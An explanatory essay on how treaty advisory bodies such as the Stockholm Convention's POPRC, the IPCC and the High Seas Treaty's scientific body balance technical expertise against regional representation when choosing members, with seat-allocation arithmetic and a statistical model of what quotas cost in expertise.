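# Regional representation and technical expertise in choosing experts for treaty advisory bodies

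## What treaty advisory bodies do and how their members are chosen

Treaties on chemicals, climate or fisheries depend on science that keeps changing after governments have signed. Most of them therefore have an advisory body, a committee or panel of experts that gives member states scientific or technical advice. Governments and officials choose its members partly for what they know and partly for where they come from, and the two criteria do not always favour the same people. For example, the parties to a chemicals treaty might need a limit on traces of a banned flame retardant in recycled plastic, to be proposed by a committee with ten seats. If the ten candidates with the most publications on the subject all work in three countries, whoever makes the appointments can choose those ten or replace some of them with people who know less about flame retardants but more about the places where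 the recycling happens.

The case is invented, but officials at the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, would recognise it. Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen interviewed 35 of its senior staff for *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* (2018). One said that much of the expertise on the relevant topics was in the UK, the US and the Netherlands, but that "you can't just have meetings with people from those parts of the world". A colleague warned that very technical areas have few experts anywhere, so putting geographic balance first may mean losing scientific expertise. The first official disagreed, saying that a balanced committee was "very doable if you try".

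### Treaty committees and assessment bodies

A treaty's own committee answers to the states that have joined the treaty. These states create the committee, usually to prepare technical guidelines or other specific outputs they need for negotiating or for carrying out what they have agreed, according to UN System-Wide Earthwatch's *Report on International Scientific Advisory Processes on the Environment and Sustainable Development* (1998). For example, the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC) serves the Stockholm Convention, a treaty against toxic chemicals that stay in the environment and travel long distances. IISD, an institute that follows UN negotiations, reported that members debated exemptions, revisions to indicative lists and ways to collect data on complex groups of chemicals at the committee's 21st meeting.

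An assessment body has the broader, more detached job of reviewing and summarising existing research. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988. It supplies reports to the parties to the UN climate convention but is not part of that convention. The UN's scientific panel on AI is another assessment body. The distinction is not strict, since the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, run their own assessment panels.

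The difference matters for selection mainly because of the number of places. According to Earthwatch, 295 scientists worked on the 1994 assessment of the ozone layer, 230 as authors and 147 as reviewers, with some doing both. An organiser with that many places can invite every leading specialist and still include people from elsewhere. A committee of twenty or thirty has too few places to do both, yet treaty parties usually set strict rules on regional representation for small expert groups, according to InforMEA, a UN information service on environmental treaties.

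Advisory bodies also differ in how directly they contribute to decisions. Li and Jiang (2025), in *Optimizing the STB/BBNJ arrangements*, contrast the IPCC, whose reports serve as a reference for policymakers, with the Legal and Technical Commission of the International Seabed Authority, which drafts specific recommendations for the Authority's Council. States still have to negotiate over those recommendations, but a government has more reason to care who sits on a commission that drafts them than who sits on a panel that reviews the literature.

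### Three ways of sitting on a committee

Some members serve as government representatives. The scientific body of the Convention on Biological Diversity is open to every party and consists of "government representatives competent in the relevant field of expertise". Open membership avoids the need to divide seats among regions, but it does not ensure that all regions take part equally. Earthwatch found that countries without experts in a field had often stayed away from advisory bodies or taken only a limited part, and that lack of money held back even developing-country experts who had the relevant knowledge.

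Others are government-designated experts. A government chooses the specialist who fills a seat, but the specialist's job is to judge the science. POPRC works this way. According to the Stockholm Convention's *POPRC Members*, its 31 members are experts in chemical assessment or management. The Conference of the Parties (COP), the meeting of all states in the treaty, confirms their appointment. They serve four-year terms, with at most two in a row.

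A member who sits in a personal capacity speaks as an individual and takes no instructions from a government or employer. WHO applies this rule to its expert committees, whose members must also not promote their institutions' policies. In the law of the sea, the United Nations' *Annex II. Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf* provides for 21 experts in geology, geophysics or hydrography to serve "in their personal capacities" on a commission concerned with the seabed more than 200 nautical miles from the coast.

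Members who serve in a "personal capacity" can still be chosen by governments. States elect the members of the continental shelf commission from among their own nationals, and that wording does not stop a state from proposing an official of its own geological survey. Similarly, under the 2023 agreement on biodiversity in the high seas, parties nominate members and the COP elects them, and the members then serve "in their expert capacity and in the best interest of the Agreement". The personal capacity rule covers how members act after appointment, and an outsider can seldom tell whether a member is following it.

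Whether a member represents a government or an industry matters more when the committee decides by consensus. Groux, Hoffman and Ottersen (2018) point out in *A Typology of Scientific Advisory Committees* that such a member can then veto any advice that goes against the interests of that government or industry. Under majority voting, the same member has only one vote.

### The case for expertise

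The most obvious reason to appoint the strongest specialists is that their advice is more likely to be right. If a treaty sets a limit wrongly, every country that applies the treaty adopts the error. Most people who use the advice cannot check it themselves, so they judge it by signs such as who took part and whether the process looked scientific.

Speed is another argument, but it is weaker than it looks because choosing quickly favours familiar experts over the best ones. WHO staff told Gopinathan and colleagues that they often had little time to find the right experts and so went back to people they already knew, whom one official called "the usual suspects". Another official had seen "a club of people" come to meeting after meeting and arrive at a single view.

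Expertise may also help a committee resist pressure from governments. A well-known scientist risks their reputation by bending a finding to suit a government, and knows the evidence well enough to defend it. This is plausible but unproven, and it does not apply to pressure from industry, because in some fields the leading specialists or their universities have ties to the companies concerned. One WHO official feared that very strict conflict-of-interest rules would leave the organisation with "people that are completely out of the business".

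The sharpest criticism of how the UN chooses experts comes from *Knowledge and Diplomacy* (2002), a study from the US National Academies. The study concluded that for decades the UN had stressed geographical representation with little regard for scientific credibility, although it said this was starting to change. It also criticized the lack of scientific peer review for much UN advice. That is a separate problem, because a committee can send its drafts out for review or fail to, however its members were chosen.

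### The cases for regional representation

Fairness is the argument that governments most often turn into rules. States that must live with the advice have a claim to help produce it, whoever their experts are. The UN's guide to *Groups of Member States* explains that states formed regional groups to help distribute seats in UN bodies. According to the UN's *Regional groups of Member States*, there are 54 states each in the African and Asia-Pacific groups, 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 29 in Western Europe and Others, and 23 in Eastern Europe, the five groups in all. These figures count Türkiye and the United States in Western Europe and Others, where both belong for electoral purposes.

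The regional groups are political units and poorly reflect where knowledge is found. Asia-Pacific includes China, Japan and South Korea along with Tuvalu and Yemen, so its seats can all be filled without anyone from a poor country. Western Europe and Others, which also covers Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Israel, includes all three countries that the WHO official named. If the ten flame-retardant specialists came from those three countries, a rule of two seats per group would admit only two of them.

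Another argument for regional representation is that local knowledge improves the advice. One of the WHO interviewees said that experts from developed countries may have no idea what it is like to work under the conditions for which they write guidelines. Someone who has run a recycling plant in Lagos or Dhaka may know that a proposed limit is impossible to measure there, and a publication count would not show that they know this. Nationality is only a rough guide to such knowledge, because a professor who left their home country at twenty and never worked there can fill the region's seat without having it.

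Another argument concerns consent, since governments may ignore even sound advice if they distrust how a committee reached it. In the early years of the IPCC, participants from developing countries began to question the lack of scientists and perspectives from their part of the world. This argument depends on whether governments believe that the process took their concerns seriously, and a government may well care more about having had a say in choosing the members than about any one member's nationality.

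The last argument is that, over the longer term, serving on advisory bodies trains people to give international advice. Earthwatch credited the Montreal Protocol's assessments with training new international experts, but found that advisory bodies seldom made such training a deliberate aim. On GESAMP, a UN group of experts on marine pollution, for example, some members had become "semi-permanent" and fewer new people were joining. The training argument is the only one of these that favours candidates because they are not yet leading specialists, and it supports term limits as much as regional seats.

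### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Researchers usually discuss these aims in a vocabulary that comes from David Cash and colleagues. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, developed it in a working paper, and a journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), gave it the form that later authors cite. Advice has credibility if its evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate. It has relevance, which they call salience, if it bears on the choices that its users actually face. And it has legitimacy if the process behind it was unbiased, respected the differing values of those with a stake in it and treated opposing views fairly. (Li and Jiang also use "legitimacy" for legal authorisation, which is a different thing.)

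All three are judgments by an audience. Readers in Geneva can trust a report that readers in Nairobi doubt, and a treaty committee's audience is all the parties to the treaty.

Cash and colleagues claim that each attribute has a threshold, below which the advice fails however well it does on the others. For example, the parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s, a huge scientific effort, because it addressed questions in which they had little interest. Cash and colleagues also claim that the attributes interact. Bringing in more participants to make a process fairer can make the science look political and therefore less credible, but a single step can also improve several attributes together. WHO staff thought geographic balance worked this way, helping the quality, relevance and legitimacy of advice. Their testimony is limited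 because they set up the committees rather than receive the advice, as governments do.

If there are thresholds, it makes sense to ask, when filling the ten seats, which attribute is in danger of falling below its threshold. A committee that already has six excellent chemists may gain little credibility from a seventh but a good deal of legitimacy from its first African member. Cash and colleagues describe what can go wrong, but they do not say where the thresholds lie, which they expect to vary by issue and over time, or how to weigh specialist expertise against regional representation. Their cases were water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries, none of which settles how to fill a global treaty committee.

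### Which criterion comes first

An older rule, for hiring UN staff, does rank competence above geography. Article 101(3) of the United Nations Charter makes "the highest standards of efficiency, competence, and integrity" the "paramount consideration", and also requires recruiters to give "due regard" to hiring "on as wide a geographical basis as possible". The International Court of Justice explained in 1987, in a passage that *The Secretariat of the United Nations* quotes, that a paramount consideration normally gets greater weight than any other but is not the only one. According to the UN Joint Inspection Unit, the General Assembly has insisted that competence and wide geographical recruitment do not conflict.

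However, the article covers the UN's own staff, not the members of advisory committees. The Assembly's position is also easier to hold for the UN secretariat, which had about 35,000 staff in 2018, than for a commission of 21 members.

Treaty negotiators have tended to make competence an entry requirement. Members of the continental shelf commission must be experts in one of three named fields, and states elect them with due regard to equitable geographical representation. The Conference of the Parties (COP) confirms experts for the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC) on the basis of equitable geographical distribution, while taking into account gender and the balance between types of expertise. The high-seas agreement asks for suitable qualifications and then lists expertise, gender and geography together, in no order of priority. Under these texts, a candidate must be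 an expert but need not be the best available. Once several candidates qualify, a weaker one from a region with empty seats can properly be chosen over a stronger one from a region that has filled its share.

The two criteria can collide at several points after that:

- **Dividing the seats.** Negotiators decide whether to fix a number for each region, and every fixed seat is closed to better candidates from elsewhere. How much expertise this costs depends on how many qualified people each region has.
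- **Nominating and appointing.** Governments may put forward people who are loyal or simply available, and whoever makes the final choice can pick only from the names on the list.
- **Taking part.** A member without travel money, time or access to data may hold a seat and have little influence on the text.
- **Writing the advice.** Members from different countries may judge the same evidence differently, or may not.
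- **Using the advice.** Governments may trust a committee more because their region has a seat on it, or may care only whether the conclusions suit them.

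## How regional seats are allotted

Negotiators who want several regions represented on an advisory body can fix a number of seats for each region or ask those choosing the members to consider geography. Fixed numbers leave little to argue about at each election, but they rule out a better-qualified candidate from a region that has filled its seats. Vaguer wording allows that choice but leaves the regional balance to be argued over each time.

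### A number for each region

POPRC, the chemicals review committee, has the strictest kind of rule, a fixed number of seats for each region. In a 2005 decision, *Establishment of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*, the parties to the Stockholm Convention divided its 31 seats into 8 for Africa, 8 for Asia-Pacific, 3 for Central and Eastern Europe, 5 for Latin America and the Caribbean, and 7 for Western Europe and Others. The COP adopts a list of governments for each region, and each government on the list designates one expert, which in effect limits each nationality to one seat. When a seat falls vacant between COPs, the region fills it by whatever procedure it chooses.

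The parties gave no reason for these numbers in their decision, but they attached a list of 193 states by region. By that list, an equal share would be one seat for every 6.2 states. Four regions come fairly close, with 6.6 to 7.3 states per seat, while Western Europe and Others has one seat for every 4.1. If the parties had divided the seats strictly by number of states, that region would have five seats instead of seven, and Asia-Pacific and Eastern Europe would have one more each.

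The split looks fairer if one counts only the 95 listed states that had already joined the treaty. Western Europe and Others still did best, with one seat for every 2.7 parties, but Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America were close behind, at 3.0 or 3.1. Eastern Europe did worst, with one seat for every four. Dividing the seats in strict proportion among those 95 states would have moved only one seat, from Western Europe and Others to Eastern Europe. The parties may therefore have based the split on membership at the time, though a fixed formula does not adjust when more states join.

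The formula does not reflect expertise either. Africa and Asia-Pacific have eight seats each, although Asia-Pacific includes China, India, Japan and South Korea, which have far larger chemical industries than any African country. Western Europe and Others has the most seats per state but less than a quarter of the total. Allotting seats by the number of specialists in persistent pollutants would probably give it more.

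When governments in each region designate members, they must consider the mix of specialisms and make sure it includes health and environment. The committee can also invite up to 30 outside experts, who support its work but do not become members. The only geographical rule for these invitations is "due consideration to the balance between developed and developing countries". The committee can therefore bring in almost as many specialists as it has members without renegotiating the regional split of seats.

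### The same number for every region

IPBES, an intergovernmental assessment body for biodiversity, has a simpler formula. Its Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, which oversees its scientific work, has 25 members, five from each UN regional group, so regions don't have to argue over how many seats each should get.

The regional groups differ in size, so giving each the same number of seats favors states in smaller groups. With five seats per region, Eastern Europe has one seat for every 4.6 UN members and Africa has one for every 10.8. If every state in a region had the same chance, an Eastern European state would be more than twice as likely as an African one to have a national on the panel. Under the POPRC formula, the Eastern European state would be slightly less likely than the African one to have a national on the panel.

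| Region | POPRC seats | Listed states per POPRC seat | Parties per POPRC seat, 2005 | UN members per seat, five seats per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 10.8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 8 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 10.8 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| Western Europe and Others | 7 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 5.8 |

Neither formula allots seats in proportion to population. Asia-Pacific, where more than half of the world's people live, has about a quarter of the seats on POPRC and a fifth of those on the IPBES panel.

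### Floors, caps and pairs

A floor guarantees each region a minimum number of seats and leaves the rest open. On the commission for the outer continental shelf, at least three of the 21 members must come from each of the five regions, which in principle leaves six seats for the strongest remaining candidates from any region. In 2009, however, the states adopted an arrangement that assigned 20 of the 21 seats by region: five each to Africa and Asia, four to Latin America and the Caribbean, and three each to Eastern Europe and to Western Europe and Others. This turned the floor into something close to a regional quota.

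The IPCC sets a much lower minimum. Under its procedures, the author team for each chapter should include at least one person from a developing country, and normally two or more. Because the rule applies to each chapter, the organisers cannot satisfy it by putting all the African and Asian authors into the chapters on Africa and Asia. But one author meets the minimum even in a team of fifteen, and an author from China or Brazil counts the same as one from Chad or Nepal.

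Nationality caps are meant to stop one country from taking too many places. The UN's scientific panel on AI has one. A cap does not guarantee any region a seat. Even with a limit of one member per country, a committee of 25 could be drawn entirely from the Western European and Others Group, which has 29 states. Caps are more useful alongside a regional quota, where they prevent a large country from filling several of its region's seats.

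Some bodies, such as the IPCC's working groups, apply a geographical rule only to their leadership, by pairing a co-chair from a developed country with one from a developing country. Pairing adds only one person, and a chair usually has more say over agendas and drafts than an ordinary member. But a pair can cover only two countries. When governments elected the leaders of the IPCC's three working groups in 2023, the developing-country co-chairs came from China, Singapore and Malaysia, and none came from Africa or Latin America.

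### What happens without numbers

The least strict rules require only that geography be considered. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, states electing the Legal and Technical Commission of the International Seabed Authority must take "due account" of the need for equitable geographical representation. The convention does not specify how many seats each region gets. It sets the total at 15 members, which the Authority's Council may increase with due regard to economy and efficiency.

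The Commission has always had more than 15 members. *Considerations in the set up and functioning of the Scientific and Technical Body* (Hassanali, Gaebel and Harden-Davies, 2025) reports that membership has ranged from 23 to 41 since the first election in 1996, with the highest number in the 2023–2027 term. Governments always nominated more people than there were seats. Council members wanted to avoid voting among them, so they elected every candidate by acclamation. They also tried repeatedly to agree how many seats each region should have but never succeeded, so no region had a limit that could justify turning a candidate away.

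Admitting everyone did not produce a regional balance either. The Commission's membership came to depend on which governments nominated candidates, and a government with nobody suitable to nominate gained nothing from the extra places.

It is less clear that the growth did any harm. Hassanali, who has served on the Commission, and his co-authors attribute the growth mainly to politics, but also note that the workload has increased. The Authority has signed 31 exploration contracts with 22 contractors since 2001, and members are busy during and between sessions. But the Commission's own reports suggest that it worked effectively with 24 members. The authors worry that a very large committee costs more, is harder to coordinate and puts less peer pressure on each member to contribute. This is their informed opinion, and they do not compare the quality of the Commission's recommendations before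 and after it grew. In early 2026, 33 of the 41 members took part in the Commission's session, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *ISA Legal and Technical Commission Concludes First Part of 31st Session* (2026).

The same organisation did agree on regional numbers for its Council, the political body that the Commission advises. The International Seabed Authority's *Election to fill vacancies in the Council* (2026) explains that states allocated 10 seats to Africa, 9 to Asia-Pacific, 8 to Western Europe and Others, 7 to Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 to Eastern Europe. The total is 37, one more than the Council has, so states agreed that Eastern Europe would keep all its seats and the other four groups would take turns giving one up.

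The most likely explanation for the difference is that the Council has a fixed size. States could not add a seat for the 37th claim, so they had to bargain over it, whereas they could add as many seats as they liked to the Commission. Treaty drafters might conclude that a firm limit on the number of seats matters as much as the wording on geography, because without one, governments can indefinitely put off deciding how to divide seats among regions.

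### The dispute over the High Seas Treaty

Negotiators are now having the same argument about the Scientific and Technical Body of the High Seas Treaty, the 2023 agreement on biodiversity in the high seas that took effect in January 2026. The body will advise on matters such as marine protected areas and environmental impact assessments. The treaty's wording on geography is almost identical to that for the Seabed Authority's Commission, and it also sets no total number of members. The treaty does set a total of 15 for another committee, on sharing the benefits of marine genetic resources.

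Hassanali and colleagues suggest a way to avoid repeating the Commission's history. If the body had 25 seats, for example, each UN regional group could propose five candidates, and the COP would elect them by acclamation if they were qualified. If a group could not agree on its five and put forward seven, all the parties would vote on that group's candidates. States could still avoid most votes, and a surplus of candidates from one region would no longer lead to extra seats. They acknowledge two weaknesses. The body could normally grow only by five seats at a time, and if a region could not find five qualified people, its spare seats would pass to other regions.

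Five seats per region would also suit the treaty's current membership better than the UN totals suggest. By October 2026 Africa had 22 of the 104 parties, or 21%, which is close to a fifth of the seats, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* (2026). However, another 32 African states have not joined, and if they all did, Africa would be as under-represented here as it is on the IPBES panel. Only parties can nominate members, so those 32 cannot yet put their experts forward.

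Governments have proposed many other sizes. The options in the United Nations' *Matrix on the terms of reference and modalities for the operation* (2025) range from about 15 members to one for every party, and include a right for every UN member state to appoint an expert. Russia wants every party to be a member, according to the United Nations' *Preparatory Commission for Marine Biodiversity Treaty Revisits Matters concerning Subsidiary Bodies, Financing*. That would remove the need to share out seats, but the committee would have more than a hundred members with today's number of parties.

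The hardest question has been whether some groups of countries should have their own seats on top of the regional ones. The Caribbean Community proposed 27 members: five from each region, one from the small island developing states, and one for Indigenous Peoples and local communities with expertise in traditional knowledge. The African Group asked for dedicated seats for the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest states. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) wanted such seats added to the regional allocations, according to *The BBNJ Will Enter into Force in January 2026* (Li, 2025). If a small-island seat came out of Asia-Pacific's five, the region's other states would have four to share.

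In a statement to the talks, *Model Terms of Reference* (2025), AOSIS's delegate argued that "equitable" representation should include a small-island seat because equity, unlike equality, tries to make up for disadvantages. The committee will advise on waters right next to these states' own maritime zones, and the treaty's principles recognise their special circumstances. The delegate also argued that only people who live and work in small islands understand what the treaty will demand of them, and that a "grand vacation" in Palau or the Seychelles does not qualify anyone. On this view, the reserved seat adds knowledge the committee would otherwise lack, provided its holder has worked in small islands.

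The treaty expressly requires representation from least developed, small island and landlocked developing states on two other committees, but for the Scientific and Technical Body it mentions only equitable geographical representation. Opponents can reasonably argue that negotiators left the requirement out deliberately, which is presumably why AOSIS relies on the treaty's general principles instead.

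Reserved seats also lead to more requests for reserved seats. Micronesia, speaking for the Pacific small island states, supported only two, one for small islands and one for the least developed countries. But landlocked developing countries also want one, and governments have raised the option of seats for archipelagic states and early-career ocean professionals. Each extra reserved seat takes up a larger share of a small committee. CLAM (2025), a group of Latin American states, proposed 18 members for a separate committee on training and technology transfer: three from each region and one each for the small islands, the least developed countries and the landlocked countries. That would reserve a sixth of the seats for these three groups.

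The last preparatory session ended in April 2026 without a settlement. Many delegates wanted the Scientific and Technical Body to be as large as possible, while one regional group preferred 20 to 30 members with the option of adding 12 later, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026). The draft that went forward includes a minimum of 13 members for the treaty's committees, with two from each region and one from each of the three special categories. This minimum is in square brackets, which in UN drafts usually means that states have not agreed. SDG Knowledge Hub's *Progress Mixed as Countries Chart Course for BBNJ Agreement COP1* (2026) quotes the Bulletin's analysts as saying that most of the session's disputes "had nothing to do with the Ocean".

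The parties will take up the terms again at their first COP, from 11 to 22 January 2027. They have not agreed whether they can elect members there, and the Institute for Security Studies warns that without early nominations and elections, the body might not be formed until the second COP. Leaving the numbers out of the treaty made it easier to conclude in 2023, but it may mean that the treaty is in force for a year or so without a scientific committee to advise its parties.

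### What regional groups hide

AOSIS also complained that the UN regional groups have "not always adequately served" small island states. These states are spread across the African, Asia-Pacific, and Latin American and Caribbean groups, where they compete with much larger countries. Micronesia's delegate said at the talks that small islands "tend to lose out" when many large countries want the same thing, according to the UN's account. A regional quota sets how many seats a group has, but the group usually decides which of its members get them, often in private.

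The POPRC formula allows the same few governments to return repeatedly. The limit of two consecutive terms applies to the individual member, so a government can replace one expert with another if its region agrees. If Asia-Pacific's eight seats rotated evenly among the 56 states on the 2005 list, each state would have one four-year term every 28 years. If China and Japan each kept a permanent seat, each of the other 54 states would have one term every 36 years.

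The first POPRC list was more mixed than this might suggest. It included three small island states (Fiji, Mauritius, and Trinidad and Tobago) and several of the world's poorest countries, among them Chad, Ethiopia and Yemen. The parties gave about half of the first members two-year terms and the rest four-year terms, so that the seats would not all fall vacant together. All three small island states got two-year terms, while China, Japan, Brazil, Mexico, South Africa and Germany got four-year terms. Regional totals do not show this pattern. There were exceptions, as the United Kingdom got two years and Sierra Leone four, and one list cannot show whether larger states went on to hold their seats for longer.

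A region can avoid favouring its larger members by rotating its seats. During the preparatory talks on the High Seas Treaty, nine Asia-Pacific states shared the region's three places on the Bureau, the small group of officers that helps run the meetings. Japan, the Philippines and Singapore held them at the third and last session. Such quick turnover is less suitable for a scientific committee. Hassanali and colleagues argue that members need terms long enough to learn how the committee works before they can contribute much, so sharing seats among more states leaves each expert with less experience.

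## How much expertise a regional quota costs

A reserved seat lowers a body's expertise only if the person who gets it is less skilled than the person who would otherwise have had it. The size of that gap depends mostly on the pools of candidates. The model below illustrates this with invented pool sizes, and it assumes at first that whoever makes the appointments knows exactly how skilled each candidate is.

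### A model with 40 seats

Suppose 2,600 people apply for 40 seats, and five regions supply 1,000, 800, 400, 250 and 150 of them. Skill, measured in standard deviations, follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same average and spread in every region. About one applicant in six is more than one standard deviation above average, and one in 44 is more than two above. Open selection takes the best 40 applicants from any region, while a regional quota takes the best eight from each.

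Both calculations need the average skill of a group taken from the top of a pool. Let p be the share selected, z the cut-off that leaves a share p above it, and φ(x) the height of the bell curve at x. The average skill of everyone above the cut-off is then

(1/p) × ∫ x φ(x) dx, from z upwards, = φ(z)/p

The integral equals φ(z) because the slope of φ at x is −xφ(x). Animal breeders call this quantity selection intensity, and training material from Excellence in Breeding gives the same formula.

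For open selection, p is 40/2,600, or 1.54%. The cut-off is 2.16, where the curve has a height of 0.0387. Dividing that height by p gives an average of 2.52. For the quota, p differs by region. The regional averages below come from the table in Groen Kennisnet's *9.5.1 Appendix*, a Dutch reference for breeders. The last column repeats the calculation with the three smaller pools averaging one standard deviation lower than the two larger ones.

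| Applicants in region | Share selected for eight seats | Average skill, equal pools | Average skill, smaller pools one lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| 800 | 1.0% | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 400 | 2.0% | 2.42 | 1.42 |
| 250 | 3.2% | 2.24 | 1.24 |
| 150 | 5.3% | 2.04 | 1.04 |
| **All 40 seats, quota** | | 2.42 | 1.82 |
| **All 40 seats, open selection** | | 2.52 | 2.39 |
| **Cost of the quota** | | 0.10 | 0.57 |

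With equal pools the quota costs about 0.1 standard deviations, which nobody would notice in a committee's work. The smallest region sends one applicant in 19 and the largest one in 125, but the bell curve thins out so fast that their members differ by only 0.7 on average. (The formula is exact only for very large pools. With pools of these sizes the cost would be about 0.02 higher.)

With unequal pools, open selection fills the 40 seats with everyone above a single cut-off of 2.02 across all five regions. Of these people, 39 come from the two larger regions and one from the other three, and their average expertise is 2.39. The quota gives those three regions 24 seats, which lowers the average by nearly 0.6, to 1.82.

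The gap in skill is much wider at the margin than on average. The last person admitted from the smallest region has a skill of about 0.6, while the first person turned away from the largest region has a skill of about 2.4. Nearly 500 of the 1,800 applicants from the two larger regions are more skilled than that last member, and some of them will know that they are.

A softer rule lowers average expertise much less. If each region has a floor of three seats and the other 25 are open, the average in the unequal case is 2.28, and the loss falls from 0.57 to 0.11. The floor brings in the best three people from each small region, who are strong candidates, and leaves out the fourth to eighth. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025), a mathematical study of hiring, likewise finds that the loss grows as the quota gets stricter, and calculates how many extra places would make up for it.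 In the unequal case here, a body of 63 could seat all of the best 40 and still have eight members from each of the smaller regions, though its average would be lower.

### When skill is hard to see

People who make appointments see publication lists and references, which measure skill with error. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) models a candidate's score as true skill plus random noise. If the noise varies as much as skill does, the best estimate of true skill for a candidate who scores two points above average is only one point above. Open selection then has less of an advantage, because some of the top scorers were lucky. Putting that much noise into the model reduces the expertise lost to the quota from 0.10 to 0.07 when the pools are equal. When the smaller pools really are one standard deviation lower, the loss falls only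 from 0.57 to 0.55, because noise obscures differences between individuals but doesn't change the gap between the pools.

Scores can also be noisier for one group than for another. Recruiters may, for example, judge candidates from their own country's universities more accurately than those from abroad. When there are few places, a selector who takes the top scores will pick too many people from the group with the noisier scores, since more of its members score very high by luck. Emelianov and colleagues prove that selecting the same proportion of each group then always raises average quality, provided that true skill has the same normal distribution in both. This result supports seats in proportion to applicants, though it is sometimes cited as a case for quotas in general. In the model, proportional seats would mean about 15, 12, 6, 4 and 2 rather than eight each. A selector who knew which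 group's scores were noisier would do even better by taking a smaller proportion of that group.

The case for reserved places is stronger when the selectors are biased. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models a committee that picks a few finalists from a majority group and a smaller minority group. True ability has the same distribution in both groups, but the committee divides every minority candidate's ability by some factor before ranking the candidates. The remedy examined is to reserve one finalist place for the minority group.

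Their simplest case has two places and a committee so biased that it ranks every majority candidate above every minority one. Without the rule it takes the two best majority candidates, and with the rule it takes the best of each group. Reserving the place therefore raises quality if the best minority candidate is better than the second-best majority one. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that ability follows a power law, as lifetime citation counts roughly do: a few people are far ahead of everyone else, and more so the smaller a parameter δ is. If the best majority candidate has an expected ability of 1, the second-best has δ/(1+δ). The best person in a group α times as large has α^(1/(1+δ)). The reserved place raises expected quality when

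α > (δ/(1+δ))^(1+δ)

With δ = 1, the minority group passes the test only if it is more than a quarter the size of the majority. Compared with a region that has 1,000 applicants, a region with 400 would pass and one with 150 would fail. The threshold never exceeds about 37%, so under total bias any group larger than that passes, whatever the value of δ. But when the minority is a quarter the size of the majority, the swap brings in a better person only 36% of the time, and any average gain comes from the occasional outstanding candidate.

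Under milder bias, it is harder to predict whether a reserved place will improve quality. If the minority group is 30% as large as the majority and the committee rates minority candidates at a tenth of their true ability, the reserved place raises quality when δ is 1. It lowers quality when δ is 0.5, because the best people are then so far ahead that even a heavily biased committee tends to notice them.

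How far this result carries over to treaty bodies depends on the kind of mistake selectors make. The WHO officials who kept returning to "the usual suspects" were overlooking experts from other regions more than underrating them, which comes close to total bias. But the result applies to one reserved place and assumes that the groups are equally able. It is a good reason to make selectors consider the best candidate from each region, but a much weaker reason to choose the eighth-best.

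### Coverage and shared mistakes

Average skill is also the wrong target for a committee that has to cover several subjects. Forty outstanding toxicologists would have a very high average but might not include anyone who knows how a recycling plant works. A selector who fills seats by subject will already pass over some higher-scoring people, and a regional quota does not lower the average any further if experts in the missing subjects happen to come from the missing regions.

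Evidence from peer review suggests that choosing experts from different places does not necessarily widen the range of subjects they cover. *Causal Effect of Group Diversity on Redundancy and Coverage in Peer-Reviewing* (Goyal, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2024) examined reviews of nearly 5,000 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference in 2020, most of which had three reviewers. Reviewers who worked on different topics, differed in seniority or belonged to different publication networks together covered more of a paper, or more of the criteria for judging it. The study found no such gain when reviewers came from different places, and geographical diversity was the only kind it examined that did not reduce repetition between reviews. These reviewers wrote separately, about papers whose quality has little to do with local conditions, so the finding is weak evidence about a committee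 that needs to know how waste is handled in Lagos. It does suggest that selectors who want a range of subjects covered should choose experts by subject.

Members who think alike make the same mistakes. If any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the judgments of 40 equally skilled members is only about as accurate as averaging those of two independent ones. At a correlation of 0.25, it is as accurate as averaging those of nearly four. A committee could therefore replace some members with less skilled ones and still become more accurate, if the new members' errors were different enough from those of the other members.

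### Hong and Page's theorem

The best-known argument for making that trade is a piece of mathematics. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, summed up their result as "diversity trumps ability". Their problem solvers look for the best of a finite set of answers, and the theorem makes four assumptions about them:

- From any starting answer, a solver ends at one that is at least as good.
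- No solver reaches the best answer from every starting point.
- At every answer except the best, at least one solver would move to a different one.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

The theorem concerns a large number of solvers drawn at random, with repeats allowed. For some group size and some draw size, a random group will outperform an equally large group of the best solvers in the draw. A big enough random group contains every type of solver, so somebody can always improve on the current answer until the group reaches the best one. In a big enough draw, the top places all go to copies of the single best solver, so the group of the best gets stuck wherever that solver does.

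Hong and Page also ran a simulation. They placed 2,000 random values between 0 and 100 around a circle and gave each solver three step lengths between 1 and 12. A solver moved ahead by one of its steps whenever that led to a higher value, and when none did, the next solver took over. Groups of the ten best solvers averaged 92.6, and groups of ten solvers chosen at random averaged 94.5.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Thompson argued that none of this applies to real people. The theorem is false as stated, because a solver who leaves one answer may move to another that is only equally good. Thompson gives an example with four answers, two of them tied, in which the whole group does no better than its best member. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem but makes it nearly trivial, since it then compares a group containing every type of solver with many copies of one.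 In Thompson's illustration with six solvers, fifty random picks will probably include all six, while the best fifty of 10,000 picks will all be copies of the same solver. The theorem does not cover a real committee, because the best 40 of 2,600 applicants are 40 different people.

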